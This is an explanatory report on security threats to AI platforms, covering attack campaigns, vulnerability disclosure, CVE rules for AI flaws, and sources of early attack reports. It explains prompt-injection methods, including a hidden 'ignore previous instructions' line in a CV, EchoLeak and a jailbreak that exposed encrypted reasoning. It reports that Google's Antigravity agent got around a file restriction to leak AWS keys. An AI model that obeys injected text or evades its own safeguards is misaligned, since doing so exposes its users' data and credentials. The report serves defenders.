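# Tracking new threats to generative AI and machine-learning platforms: first reports, vulnerability disclosure and the speed of attack

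## Background: the parts of an AI platform and the life of a software flaw

An AI platform is the software and services people use to build, store, run and connect machine-learning models. Most now serve large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text they receive. A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into answers for customers, searches of company files, changes to a database or commands on a computer.

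This software contains faults, as all software does, and attackers look for them. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes a campaign that began in late 2023 and hit servers running Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines. Security researchers called the campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure to reach real AI workloads. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three more intrusions, each into a different kind of AI platform. The intruders sought stored passwords and keys in all three and computing power in two.

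### The layers, and what an attacker gains at each

The innermost layer is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies them has a working model without having paid for the training. In a later campaign against Ray, in 2025, intruders copied proprietary models and datasets along with source code and cloud credentials, according to Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*. An attacker who can alter the weights before other people load them may also be able to plant a hidden trigger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) places this risk at the stage of packaging and distribution.

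To use the weights, someone has to load them into an inference server, a program that runs requests (prompts) through the model and returns the output. An intruder on this server may be able to read what users send to the model. The server also usually needs graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to buy or rent, so attackers have an obvious reason to want its computing power. In the ShadowRay campaign, attackers used the GPUs of compromised machines to mine cryptocurrency. The 2025 attackers were more careful. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports that they held processor use to about 60 per cent and hid their GPU use from Ray's own monitoring.

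The framework that builds agents and workflows sits above the inference server. An agent is a model working in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt so the model can propose the next action. Langflow, an open-source agent builder, lets users assemble these loops by dragging boxes on a screen. The boxes need to connect to other services, so a Langflow server typically holds database passwords, cloud credentials and API keys, which are secret strings that identify a paying customer to a service. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the most advanced intruder on a set of decoy Langflow servers in March 2026 printed the server's environment variables, where such secrets are usually stored, and then searched the disk for configuration files and databases.

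Two of Microsoft's cases also belong to this layer. Kestra is a workflow engine, built to run tasks, so an intruder who got past the login could define a new task and have Kestra run it. The intruder then queried Docker, which runs applications on one machine in separate "containers", and read secrets belonging to the neighbouring containers. RAGFlow handles retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The intruder there altered the application's start-up code to copy each model provider's key when a user entered it, but installed no mining software. The alteration could survive a restart.

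How much an agent can do depends on the tools and data that its operators connect to it. Each connection used to need its own custom code. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, to replace those one-off integrations. The owner of a tool or data source runs an MCP server, and the AI application contains an MCP client that communicates with it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* listed ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do whatever these connections permit, which might include reading a shared drive or posting messages in an employee's name. The official MCP specification tells developers to treat every tool as arbitrary code execution, and to distrust a tool's description of itself unless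 it comes from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce user consent, so each application has to build that in.

Developers rarely write all of these parts themselves. They download code from package registries such as PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and weights from model registries, or hubs, such as Hugging Face. An attacker who gets a malicious file into a registry doesn't need to break into anyone's server, because the victims install it themselves. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting to model providers. Intruders used a leaked access token to upload two malicious releases to PyPI, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Their code ran as soon as a program imported any part of the package. It collected login keys for other machines, cloud and database credentials, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, according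 to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. Model files carry a similar risk, since some formats and loaders allow a downloaded model to run code on the machine that opens it.

The outermost layer is the hosted service. Many companies rent a model from a provider instead of running one themselves. The provider keeps the weights and the inference servers, and the customer holds an API key. A thief with that key can use the model at the customer's expense, and an intruder inside the service might reach many customers' data. Companies that use several providers often put a gateway between themselves and the providers, and LiteLLM can also serve as one. In Microsoft's first case, the intruder copied the secrets from a LiteLLM gateway's environment, including a database connection string. The intruder then used that string to extract the tables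 that held the providers' keys and the keys the gateway issues to its own users. Microsoft advises organisations to guard a gateway as they would their most sensitive secrets store.

A provider can fix its own servers once for every customer, but with software in this outer layer, such as Langflow or LiteLLM, everyone who installed a copy has to install the fix themselves.

### The life of one flaw

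Flowyard is a fictional agent builder with a flaw modelled on the one Sysdig described in Langflow. It lets users share a workflow by public link, and a visitor can run the workflow without logging in. A security researcher notices that the server will accept an entire workflow from the visitor in place of the stored one. If that workflow contains Python code, the server runs it. Anyone on the internet can therefore run any program on any Flowyard server they can reach. Security bulletins call this "unauthenticated remote code execution".

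The researcher has discovered a vulnerability, a fault in a particular product that lets someone break its security. The general type of fault is called a weakness. Here the weakness is code injection, which can occur in thousands of products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE started in 2006, numbers each type, and code injection is CWE-94. The catalogue had more than 900 entries in 2024, according to Cisco.

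Flowyard's flaw is an ordinary one, which is realistic. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub for packages related to language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (loading data in a way that lets it run code), with 22 each. The study found no weakness unique to language-model software, but its sample covers only advisories for software packages, so it would mostly miss faults in how a model behaves.

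To confirm the flaw, the researcher writes a short program that sends a crafted workflow to a test server and gets back the name of the account Flowyard runs under. This program is an exploit, which is code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability to do something the product's security should prevent. An exploit that only demonstrates the flaw is called a "proof of concept". If a criminal had found the flaw first and used it before Flowyard's maker had a fix, it would have been a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare.

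The researcher now reports the flaw privately to the maker and names a date on which she intends to publish. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later, by an agreed or announced date, is called coordinated disclosure. The time between her report and the publication of details is the disclosure window. If the maker does not answer, she can turn to a coordinator, an outside body that passes reports along and brings the parties together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), one of the oldest, has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

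Flowyard's engineers first check that the report is accurate and decide how urgent it is. Then they write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and the researcher confirms that it works. The engineers also look for a workaround, such as switching off public links, for people who cannot update at once.

The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program is an international effort to give every publicly disclosed vulnerability a common identifier. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), organisations called CNAs may assign these identifiers, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software makers that number the flaws in their own products; others are research groups, coordinators or companies that run bug bounties. A CNA can assign an identifier before publication, so that it appears in the first announcement.

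On the agreed day, Flowyard's maker releases the patched version with an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw, the affected versions and what users should do. The CNA publishes the CVE record, the public entry under the new identifier. News reports, scanning tools and administrators can then use that identifier to refer to the same flaw without confusion. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may then add a severity score, the type of weakness and a standard product name. The product name lets a company's software match the record against a list of the company's installed products.

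Attackers also read advisories, and a skilled one can work out how to build an exploit from an advisory that names the faulty part of the program and a patch that shows which lines changed. With the Langflow flaw, attackers did not even need the patch. Sysdig saw working attacks within a day of the advisory, when no exploit code was public, and concluded that the attackers had built their exploits from the advisory's text. It observed the attacks through honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to record attacks. Exploitation in the wild is the use of a vulnerability against real systems, outside research and testing. If attackers exploit the Flowyard flaw in the wild, the US agency CISA may add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which many organisations use to decide what to fix first.

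The last step is for the people who run Flowyard to install the patched version. They remain open to attack until they do, and the time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. If attackers have already entered a server, the patch alone will not end the incident. Stolen keys keep working until someone cancels them. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the intruder had also added their own login key to the machine, which no update to LiteLLM would remove.

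CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a software flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC notes that the phases can recur or happen in a different order, and that some never happen. When MITRE wrote up ShadowRay in December 2024, the flaw in Ray still had no patch because the vendor disputed that it was a flaw. The vendor held that Ray was never meant to run outside a strictly controlled network.

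### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Flowyard's flaw was in a few lines of code, and a patch could remove it. Some attacks target the model itself, and the life cycle of a software flaw doesn't describe them well.

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a recruiter's software might ask a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and an applicant might hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. If the model complies, the applicant has steered a system they had no access to. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It is "indirect" prompt injection because the instruction arrives in outside material. In the "direct" kind, the attacker types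 the instruction to the model.

The essay's title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, because everything in the prompt is one run of text and the model only predicts what comes next. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to give their own instructions priority or by marking outside material as data. He doubts that anything will rule it out completely, so he recommends limiting what a model can do while it handles text from strangers. A hidden line that hijacks a CV scorer can do little harm if the scorer can only return a score, but is far more dangerous if it can also send email and open personnel files.

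A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its maker trained it to refuse. For example, a homework helper for children might be trained never to swear, but swear anyway when a pupil asks it to write the part of a bad-tempered sailor in a school play. The pupil has not broken into the system or used a third party's text. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of risks from a software-security foundation, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Natanzi and Tang define the two separately and acknowledge that they overlap. The separate definitions are more useful for anyone handling reports, because a jailbreak report is mainly about the model's training, whereas a prompt-injection report usually also concerns the application that gave the model its permissions.

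Neither kind of report clearly fits Flowyard's story. A maker can retrain a model so that one wording stops working, but another may still succeed. It is often unclear which version counts as fixed, and people disagree about whether such a fault is a vulnerability. The broader term AI flaw covers any reportable fault in an AI system, including harmful behaviour that doesn't breach security.

How much damage a new attack can do depends on where someone first sees it, how word of it reaches the people who can fix it, and whether the defenders of other systems hear in time to act. This applies both to attacks that exploit a faulty line of code and to those that use a hidden sentence in a CV.

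## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

A flaw can receive a CVE identifier if it counts as a vulnerability. Companies that use the product could easily never hear of other flaws, which may do just as much harm. Much of the argument about attacks on language models is therefore about how to define a vulnerability.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the difference between an attack technique, a weakness, a vulnerability and an incident. Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents, and an attacker could send an email whose text made Copilot leak data. The attack technique is indirect prompt injection, which works against many products. The weakness is, roughly, that the software puts a stranger's text into the prompt and does not stop that text from acting as an instruction. The vulnerability is the particular fault in Copilot, identified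 as CVE-2025-32711. If someone used such an email to take a real company's documents, that would be an incident.

Incidents can also happen without a vulnerability in any product, as when a thief finds an API key on a public web page and runs up a bill. The broader term "AI flaw" covers both Copilot's fault and the homework helper that swears at a child.

People often use "prompt injection" to mean more than one thing. It is the name of a technique, but the CWE catalogue also lists it as a weakness, and a headline may call one case "a prompt injection vulnerability". Strictly, a technique can't be a vulnerability. The dispute is over whether a product has a vulnerability if the technique works against it.

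According to Cisco, the CWE's July 2024 release added CWE-1426, for software that does not properly validate an AI model's output. The maintainers also revised CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that mishandle inputs an attacker has altered, and added AI examples to older entries such as command injection and SQL injection. Those examples belong there because a model's output can carry the same attacks to software with the same weaknesses.

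Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427. Its description covers prompts that software builds from data an outsider can control, and notes that a model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from others. The accompanying guidance restricts the entry to cases where the software fails to neutralise that data as it builds the prompt. A different entry may fit better for jailbreaks, or where the mistake was to trust the outside source at all, as can happen with indirect injection. People who agree that Copilot had a fault may therefore disagree about its type.

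### The test in the CVE rules

CNAs, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, decide case by case whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs took effect on 25 August 2026. Section 4.1 defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality (by reading something private), integrity (by changing something without permission) or availability (by stopping something from working).

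The definition continues, after a semicolon, with a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It isn't clear whether this second half restates the first or adds an alternative. The difference is important for AI systems because the first half requires a weakness in a product, while the second might cover a system that behaves badly even though nobody can point to a faulty line of code.

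Most of the detailed tests that follow use "should", which the rules define as a recommendation, so a CNA can depart from them. Conditions that have no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. Impacts include greater access for the attacker and reduced availability of the target. A CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology. The rules list artificial intelligence as one of these types, so a CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the
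 condition involves AI.

Two further rules favour assigning an identifier. If a product's maker decides that the product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree, though there is no matching rule for a maker that denies it. If a CNA still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can refer to the "Vulnerability-like" issue while they argue about it.

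### Four hard cases

Some model file formats, including pickle, a common way of saving Python objects, can run code when the file is loaded. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* places this fault in the framework that loads the file, because converting the model to a safe format or switching frameworks removes the risk. The CVE rules lead to the same conclusion, because the loader is a product, unsafe deserialisation is its weakness, and the attacker gains access to a machine.

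CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a booby-trapped file that someone wrote as malware gets no identifier. They may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, which could cover a well-known model that an intruder has altered. NVIDIA makes a similar exception for models that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning the training data. The poisoned weights are a specific file, so an identifier could help users find and remove it. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models came from will often work better.

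EchoLeak passes the test on its effect, since an email could make Copilot release data that a company meant to keep private. It also violates an implicit security policy, since no customer needs to write down that a stranger's email should not control what an assistant does with company files. The weakness is harder to locate, because models normally follow instructions in their prompts. A CNA that reads the definition's second half as an alternative to the first doesn't have to locate the weakness first.

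Copilot is also a hosted service, so customers have no patch to install. The rules still allow public records of vulnerabilities in hosted services, and they include a special tag for records that concern only those services. CNAs should disclose and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, even if only the maker has to act.

**A jailbreak of a bare model.** Suppose a model has no tools or private data and answers only one user, who gets it to write something its maker trained it to refuse. The user has gained no access to a system or to anyone else's data, and the service keeps running. Judging by the rules' examples of security impact, a CNA should probably not call this a vulnerability.

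A jailbreak violates the maker's explicit policy on refusals, which could make it a vulnerability if a policy about content counts as a *security* policy. A ban on swearing clearly doesn't. A ban on explaining how to build a weapon comes closer, but the harm would still fall on people outside the system, and the model would remain as secure as before.

The rules on detection also weigh against assigning an identifier. CNAs should not treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or exploit mitigation technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. The rule fits a filter that screens prompts for jailbreaks well, though it wasn't written with chatbots in mind. It fits refusal training less well, and a critic might call such training fundamentally ineffective because people keep finding ways around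 it.

In the 2025 version of this rule, the CVE Program gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. A filter advertised as blocking a named jailbreak could have fallen under that example if it failed. The 2026 version no longer contains the example. The jailbreak itself is still an AI flaw, and people can report it through channels outside the CVE system.

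The answer changes if the same model can take actions. A jailbreak that makes a customer-service agent show one customer another's records gives the attacker more access, and the product that connected the model to those records has failed to protect them.

CVE-2023-48022 is Ray's lack of a login, which lets anyone who can reach a Ray server run code on it. Ray's maker disputes the CVE, calling this intended design.

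Under the 2025 rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The August 2026 version keeps that presumption and adds that CNAs should count a default that enables direct exploitation or whose effect on security would surprise users. It also adds that they may decide a default is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known.

The first part of this guidance supports Ray's critics and the second supports Ray's maker, but the critics seem to have the better case. Anyone who can reach the server can exploit the default, and the exception for well-known defaults is discretionary. The danger was also probably not widely known, since attackers found enough exposed servers for campaigns in both 2023–24 and 2025. Even if the documentation was clear, many operators missed or ignored it.

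Under another rule, CNAs should agree that a vulnerability existed if the maker changes a default setting to address it. This might give a maker that doesn't want the setting called a vulnerability a small reason to leave it unchanged.

The new guidance does not apply retroactively, so it doesn't reopen the original assignment. The CVE system lets both views stand in such disagreements, possibly indefinitely. A contested record carries a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and CVE Program members who display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, the Board asked for a list of all open disputed records to review. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others preferred to show both sides and let users choose their response. For a company that runs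 Ray, the missing login matters more than the label. There was still no patch when MITRE wrote up the case, so operators had to keep their servers off the open internet to protect themselves.

### The CVE Program's attempt at guidance

The CVE AI Working Group exists to settle which AI flaws should receive identifiers. It began as a couple of extra meetings, which had grown into a regular discussion by August 2024 (CVE Program, 2024). The Board, which approves the program's rules, had not voted to create a working group, so it asked for a charter.

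By January 2025 the group had surveyed its members on which of several specific cases should get a CVE identifier. The survey produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). (Microsoft Teams Copilot drafted those notes before people at the program reviewed them, so "surprisingly" may not have been a member's word.) *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, says the group included specialists in both AI and vulnerabilities. If such people disagreed about specific cases, individual CNAs were unlikely to decide consistently on their own.

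The group tried to distinguish between models, systems, architecture and parameters. These distinctions matter because very few vulnerabilities are in models if "model" means a file of weights, but a great many are if it means the chatbot that a customer talks to, including its memory and its connections to other services.

In April the CVE Program (2025) expected to review the first draft of a written guide, the "AI Playbook", on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. The date for the first draft later moved to 7 July (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). By then the group had also collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to support its work with the people who maintain the CWE and the CVSS severity scores.

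The group presented its draft playbook to the Board on 1 October 2025. The playbook is for organisations that release products containing AI, and it covers problems such as unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Participants said more precise guidance was needed on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits, and they broadly supported publishing case studies. They did not decide whether the playbook should be a white paper or a blog post.

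It is not clear that the group ever published a final version, and the binding rules have hardly changed. The list of changes in the August 2026 revision contains nothing specific to AI, and the sentence that forbids CNAs from deciding based on the type of technology alone was already in the 2025 version. A CNA that receives a report of prompt injection still has to apply general rules and its own judgement.

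### What the existing records contain

The records that CNAs have published give some idea of how they have used that judgement. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. These were far too many to read by hand, so the study used a system of several AI agents, in which an "actor" proposes an answer and a "critic" reviews it. The system sorted each record into one of three groups: not related to AI, AI supply chain (traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI), or adversarial AI (attacks aimed at the behaviour of a model). It then matched the adversarial records to a list of attack types published by NIST, the US standards institute.

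About 1.57 per cent of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05 per cent of all records (about 1,340) and adversarial flaws 0.52 per cent (about 670). This two-to-one ratio fits the working group's view that most problems are in the software around the model. It also fits the study of GitHub advisories in the previous section, which found that code injection and similar old weaknesses dominate. Disclosures of adversarial flaws increased from 2024.

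These figures are rough estimates. AI-related records are so rare that even a small error rate in the classifier would badly distort the count. If it mislabelled just 1 per cent of the records unrelated to AI, it would add about 1,260 false cases, nearly twice the size of the adversarial group. Maugeri recommends that future work use more advanced language models and give them the full text of advisories and the related weakness entries, which suggests that the short descriptions in CVE records often contain too little information to classify the vulnerability.

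A more serious problem with using the study to settle the dispute is that it counts only flaws that already have a CVE record. If CNAs turn away reports about model behaviour because they doubt that it counts as a vulnerability, the adversarial share will be low however common such flaws are. Some of NIST's attack types were underrepresented in the records, and Maugeri calls for more research and more detailed reporting on them. Those attacks may be rare in practice, or nobody may think to request a CVE for them.

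### Whose fault is a prompt injection?

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models and software to run them, has argued in detail that CVEs generally shouldn't apply to models. Its argument concerns adversarial attacks on models in general. Applied to prompt injection, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A CVE identifier exists to track a discrete, fixable weakness in a particular piece of software.
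2. A model that follows an injected instruction has not malfunctioned. It applied its parameters to the text in front of it, as it does with every prompt.
3. Any model that accepts unrestricted input is open to such manipulation. An identifier for one model would repeat what is true of all of them, and would not help its users fix anything.
4. Susceptibility to prompt injection is therefore a property of models as a class, and not a vulnerability in any one of them.

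The first premise is stricter than the CVE rules. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available, so a flaw can still be a vulnerability even if nobody knows how to remove it. Whether two flaws can be fixed independently matters mainly for deciding if they need one identifier or two.

The second premise is true, but a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still give strangers access, which is the complaint about Ray. NVIDIA summarises the CVE definition as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This summary omits the half of the definition that covers conditions and behaviours allowing someone to violate a security policy, which best describes an assistant following instructions in a stranger's email.

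The third premise is the most persuasive, at least for models on their own. Publishing a separate record for each of the hundreds of models that can be misled would help nobody. But the premise doesn't apply to products, which differ greatly in what a misled model can do. The CV scorer from the previous section and a mail assistant might use the same model, but only the assistant can leak mail. Its users could therefore learn something from a record about it that isn't true of every other product.

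So the conclusion may be right about models, but the products built on them could still receive CVEs. NVIDIA accepts this and compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passes it unsafe queries. CNAs routinely assign CVEs to applications with that fault. NVIDIA says that any CVE for an adversarial attack, if one is appropriate, should also go to the application. The comparison is imperfect, for the reason David C gives, so application developers can't rely on cleaning the input and have to limit what the model can reach.

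The CVE rules include a test for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, all of them share one. If the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers. For prompt injection, the result depends on what counts as secure use. No known method guarantees that a model will ignore a malicious instruction, but a developer can build a product in which obeying one does little damage. If such a design counts as secure use, each vulnerable product would get its own identifier, as it would if the CNA were unsure.

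Products built around a model already have vulnerability identifiers. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from the security company Expel, lists several for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They include a command injection flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20, and a data-exfiltration flaw, for which the advice was to update to version 2.0.65. The records concern the program that runs commands and handles files, and users could protect themselves by updating it without waiting for a model that nobody can fool.

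The choice between the two views affects who has to act. If prompt injection is only a property of models, no particular maker has a vulnerability to fix. Developers should still design their applications carefully, but customers of a careless developer get no identifier to search for and perhaps no notice at all. Zafran complains that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems delays fixes after the problems are discovered. Zafran sells security products, so it has an interest in more flaws having identifiers, but its complaint is reasonable.

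If the vulnerability is in the product, the company that gave the model its access has to change the product. It might remove a permission, require a person to approve certain actions, or keep private files out of any prompt that contains a stranger's text. Microsoft can make such a change to Copilot for everyone, but customers who install software themselves also have to update it. The model's maker can help by training it to resist injected instructions, but the product's maker still has to limit the model's access.

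Suppose a company responds to an attack by adding a filter that recognises the malicious wording, and a week later someone gets past it by rephrasing the attack. Under the rule on imperfect detection, this should not normally count as a new vulnerability. But CNAs may also treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, or keep using the existing identifier. Which treatment applies probably depends on whether the company has reduced what the model can reach. If it has only added a filter, the original vulnerability is arguably still there.

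Sometimes the company using an AI product, rather than the maker of the model or the product, grants the dangerous access. A company might install a general-purpose agent that is safe by default and then connect it to its payroll through an MCP server. CNAs should not treat it as a vulnerability when an authorised user makes a well-documented change to a product's default settings. If an injected instruction then makes the agent leak payroll data, there may be no CVE record, and the company that made the connection has to fix the problem.

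## Where new attacks are first reported

Many attacks on AI systems never get a CVE record, so a security team that reads only CVE records will miss them. When a record does appear, someone may have described the technique months or years earlier in a preprint, blog post or mailing list message.

A first report is the earliest public account that gives readers enough detail to recognise an attack or try it. A private message to a product's maker doesn't count, because others who need to defend against the attack can't read it.

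A first report can describe a demonstration, a product finding or an observed attack. In a demonstration, a researcher shows that a technique works, often on a system built for the test. A product finding shows that it works against a product people use, such as Copilot. An observed attack is one that somebody has recorded against real systems. These events can be years apart or come in a different order, and some never happen.

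Demonstrations are easily confused with real attacks. As a demonstration, researchers at Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open-source language model, to make false historical claims, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name PoisonGPT. It passed benchmarks and answered most questions normally, according to SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes what appears to be the same case as a real incident and a backdoor "in the wild", though neither article mentions a victim. A company that read only the Infosecurity article might spend money on the wrong defence.

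In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, says most supply-chain incidents currently hit package repositories and developers' everyday tools, while poisoned weights and compromised MCP servers appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. This is his impression rather than a count, and he warns that a single discovered campaign could change this overnight. He gives one example of a newer technique that criminals already use, from a campaign called Phantom Raven. AI coding tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The attackers watch for these invented names, then publish malicious packages under them in public repositories.

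### Researchers and security firms

New techniques tend to appear first in preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Researchers can publish a technique even if it has no victims and affects no product on sale. A good preprint names the models tested and gives the method and success rates, so that other groups can repeat the work. But they may not have done so by the time the preprint appears, and an attack that works in a laboratory may fail against a product with other defences. Researchers also have an incentive to report striking results, which attract citations. Conference talks have much the same strengths and faults, but organisers usually choose them from a summary, and the audience may have to wait for the full details.

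Preprints can also describe flaws in products. Some model providers send customers a model's intermediate reasoning in encrypted form. The software developer Simon Willison describes a paper showing that all the models in a family used the same encryption key. The researchers could feed an encrypted block to the weakest model in the family and jailbreak it into printing the reasoning in plain text. The providers had apparently closed the hole by the time Willison wrote about it, so readers of the paper learned about a flaw that the providers already knew about.

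Blogs are faster because the author can publish the same day. Willison also relays an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Injected text told the agent to collect AWS keys (AWS is Amazon's cloud service) from a settings file and then open a web address containing the keys, which would send them to whoever controlled the address. By default, Antigravity refuses to open files that a project lists as excluded from its shared code, including this settings file. The model found a way around the restriction, and the researchers published that part of its reasoning. This is better evidence than most blog posts offer for a flaw in a product, but it doesn't show whether a thief has ever tried the attack.

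Security firms have an advantage in reporting observed attacks, because their software runs on customers' machines and their staff investigate break-ins. Jadepuffer, a two-stage ransomware attack on AI software, destroyed a trained model in July 2026. A university group would have had little chance of seeing it. Sysdig's researchers were the first to describe it, according to Acuris' *Protecting the AI Supply Chain From a Growing Wave of Attacks*.

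The firms also sell products meant to stop the attacks they report. SentinelOne writes that its product stopped three supply-chain attacks in the spring of 2026, including the one on LiteLLM, on the day each began and without prior knowledge of the malicious code. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, and a firm has little reason to write about attacks its product missed. The most useful posts include network addresses, file names and samples that other companies can search for in their own logs, which lets readers test the evidence even if they distrust the firm's claims about its product.

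### Makers' advisories and mailing lists

A vendor's advisory is usually the best source on which versions of a product have a flaw and which version fixes it, but it is rarely the first public report of the attack technique. Vendors can check a claim against their own code, which outsiders often can't do, though they also have reasons to delay publishing until a patch is ready and to describe the damage mildly. A vendor that disputes the flaw, as Ray's did, may not publish an advisory.

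Maintainers of open-source projects on GitHub can publish their own security advisories, and GitHub's staff review those that enter its main database, which makes the advisories convenient to search. Like software makers' advisories generally, they can miss threats because nothing appears until someone accepts that a particular package has a fault.

Mailing lists are less tidy but sometimes carry reports earlier. Open-source developers announce and discuss flaws on oss-security, a public list. Subscribers can reply with corrections, so much of the checking is public. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to oss-security (Dahlman, 2026), gives 14 days as the longest embargo allowed for issues sent to "these lists". A flaw sent to them should therefore become public fairly soon, even if the patch is late.

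Subscribers can also discuss behaviour that a maker doesn't consider a flaw. Dahlman quotes the makers of Cursor, a coding agent, as saying that the agent can read files without asking and that this is "by design". The makers are unlikely to issue an advisory about it, but a company that runs Cursor would want to know.

The lists cover hosted services and closed-weight models poorly, since most subscribers work on open-source software. They are also getting crowded. Jeremy Stanley, to whom Dahlman was replying, wrote that his projects faced a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from researchers using language models. Subscribers have little to sell, although a well-known discovery can help a career. The greater danger is probably that an important message gets lost among minor ones.

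### Honeypots and planted credentials

Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so almost everything in its logs comes from scanners, attackers or people who reached it by mistake.

Honeypots are good at catching the early, automated stage of an attack. In January 2026, the same prompt kept appearing in logs described by Stevens (2026), a volunteer analyst, who took the title *How many states are there in the United States?* from it. The sender would learn from a sensible answer that the address led to a working language model. Stevens concluded that the senders wanted to find unprotected models and use them at the owner's expense, not necessarily break into them.

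Planted credentials, also called canary tokens, let the operator keep tracking a thief who has left the system, which an ordinary log can't do. The operator creates a real login key for an empty cloud account, leaves it where a thief might look, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate user or program has a reason to use the key, so a single use shows that someone took it.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, described a small set of honeypots with such keys in files named ".env", where developers often keep passwords. Over six days, six rented machines on Google's cloud took 53 of the keys. The thief tried the keys on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models, within ten seconds of each theft, and chose the cheapest model. Presumably this was a quick test of whether a key worked. The requests carried a false label, "GrokBot", to pass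 as a web crawler. hrbrmstr considers the false identity an old trick and the way of spending the stolen keys new.

Honeypots sometimes attract victims as well as attackers. Security Arsenal relays the case of a researcher who put a decoy model server online. Scanners found it, and strangers gave it the names of popular models and listed it in directories of "free" AI services. A real coding agent then connected to it. The agent's request contained its conversation history, a list of files and the full set of tools it could run on its owner's computer. The researcher did not use the tools, but a criminal could have sent back instructions to run them.

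Honeypot records are strong evidence that someone is attacking a type of system, but weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. An intruder targeting one company will never visit the honeypot, and an experienced one might recognise it. Operators also see attacks only on the software they imitate, and nobody can set up a copy of Microsoft's own Copilot servers. Many operators are security companies with an interest in alarming their readers, but other operators can compare the findings with their own logs.

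### The Dragos study

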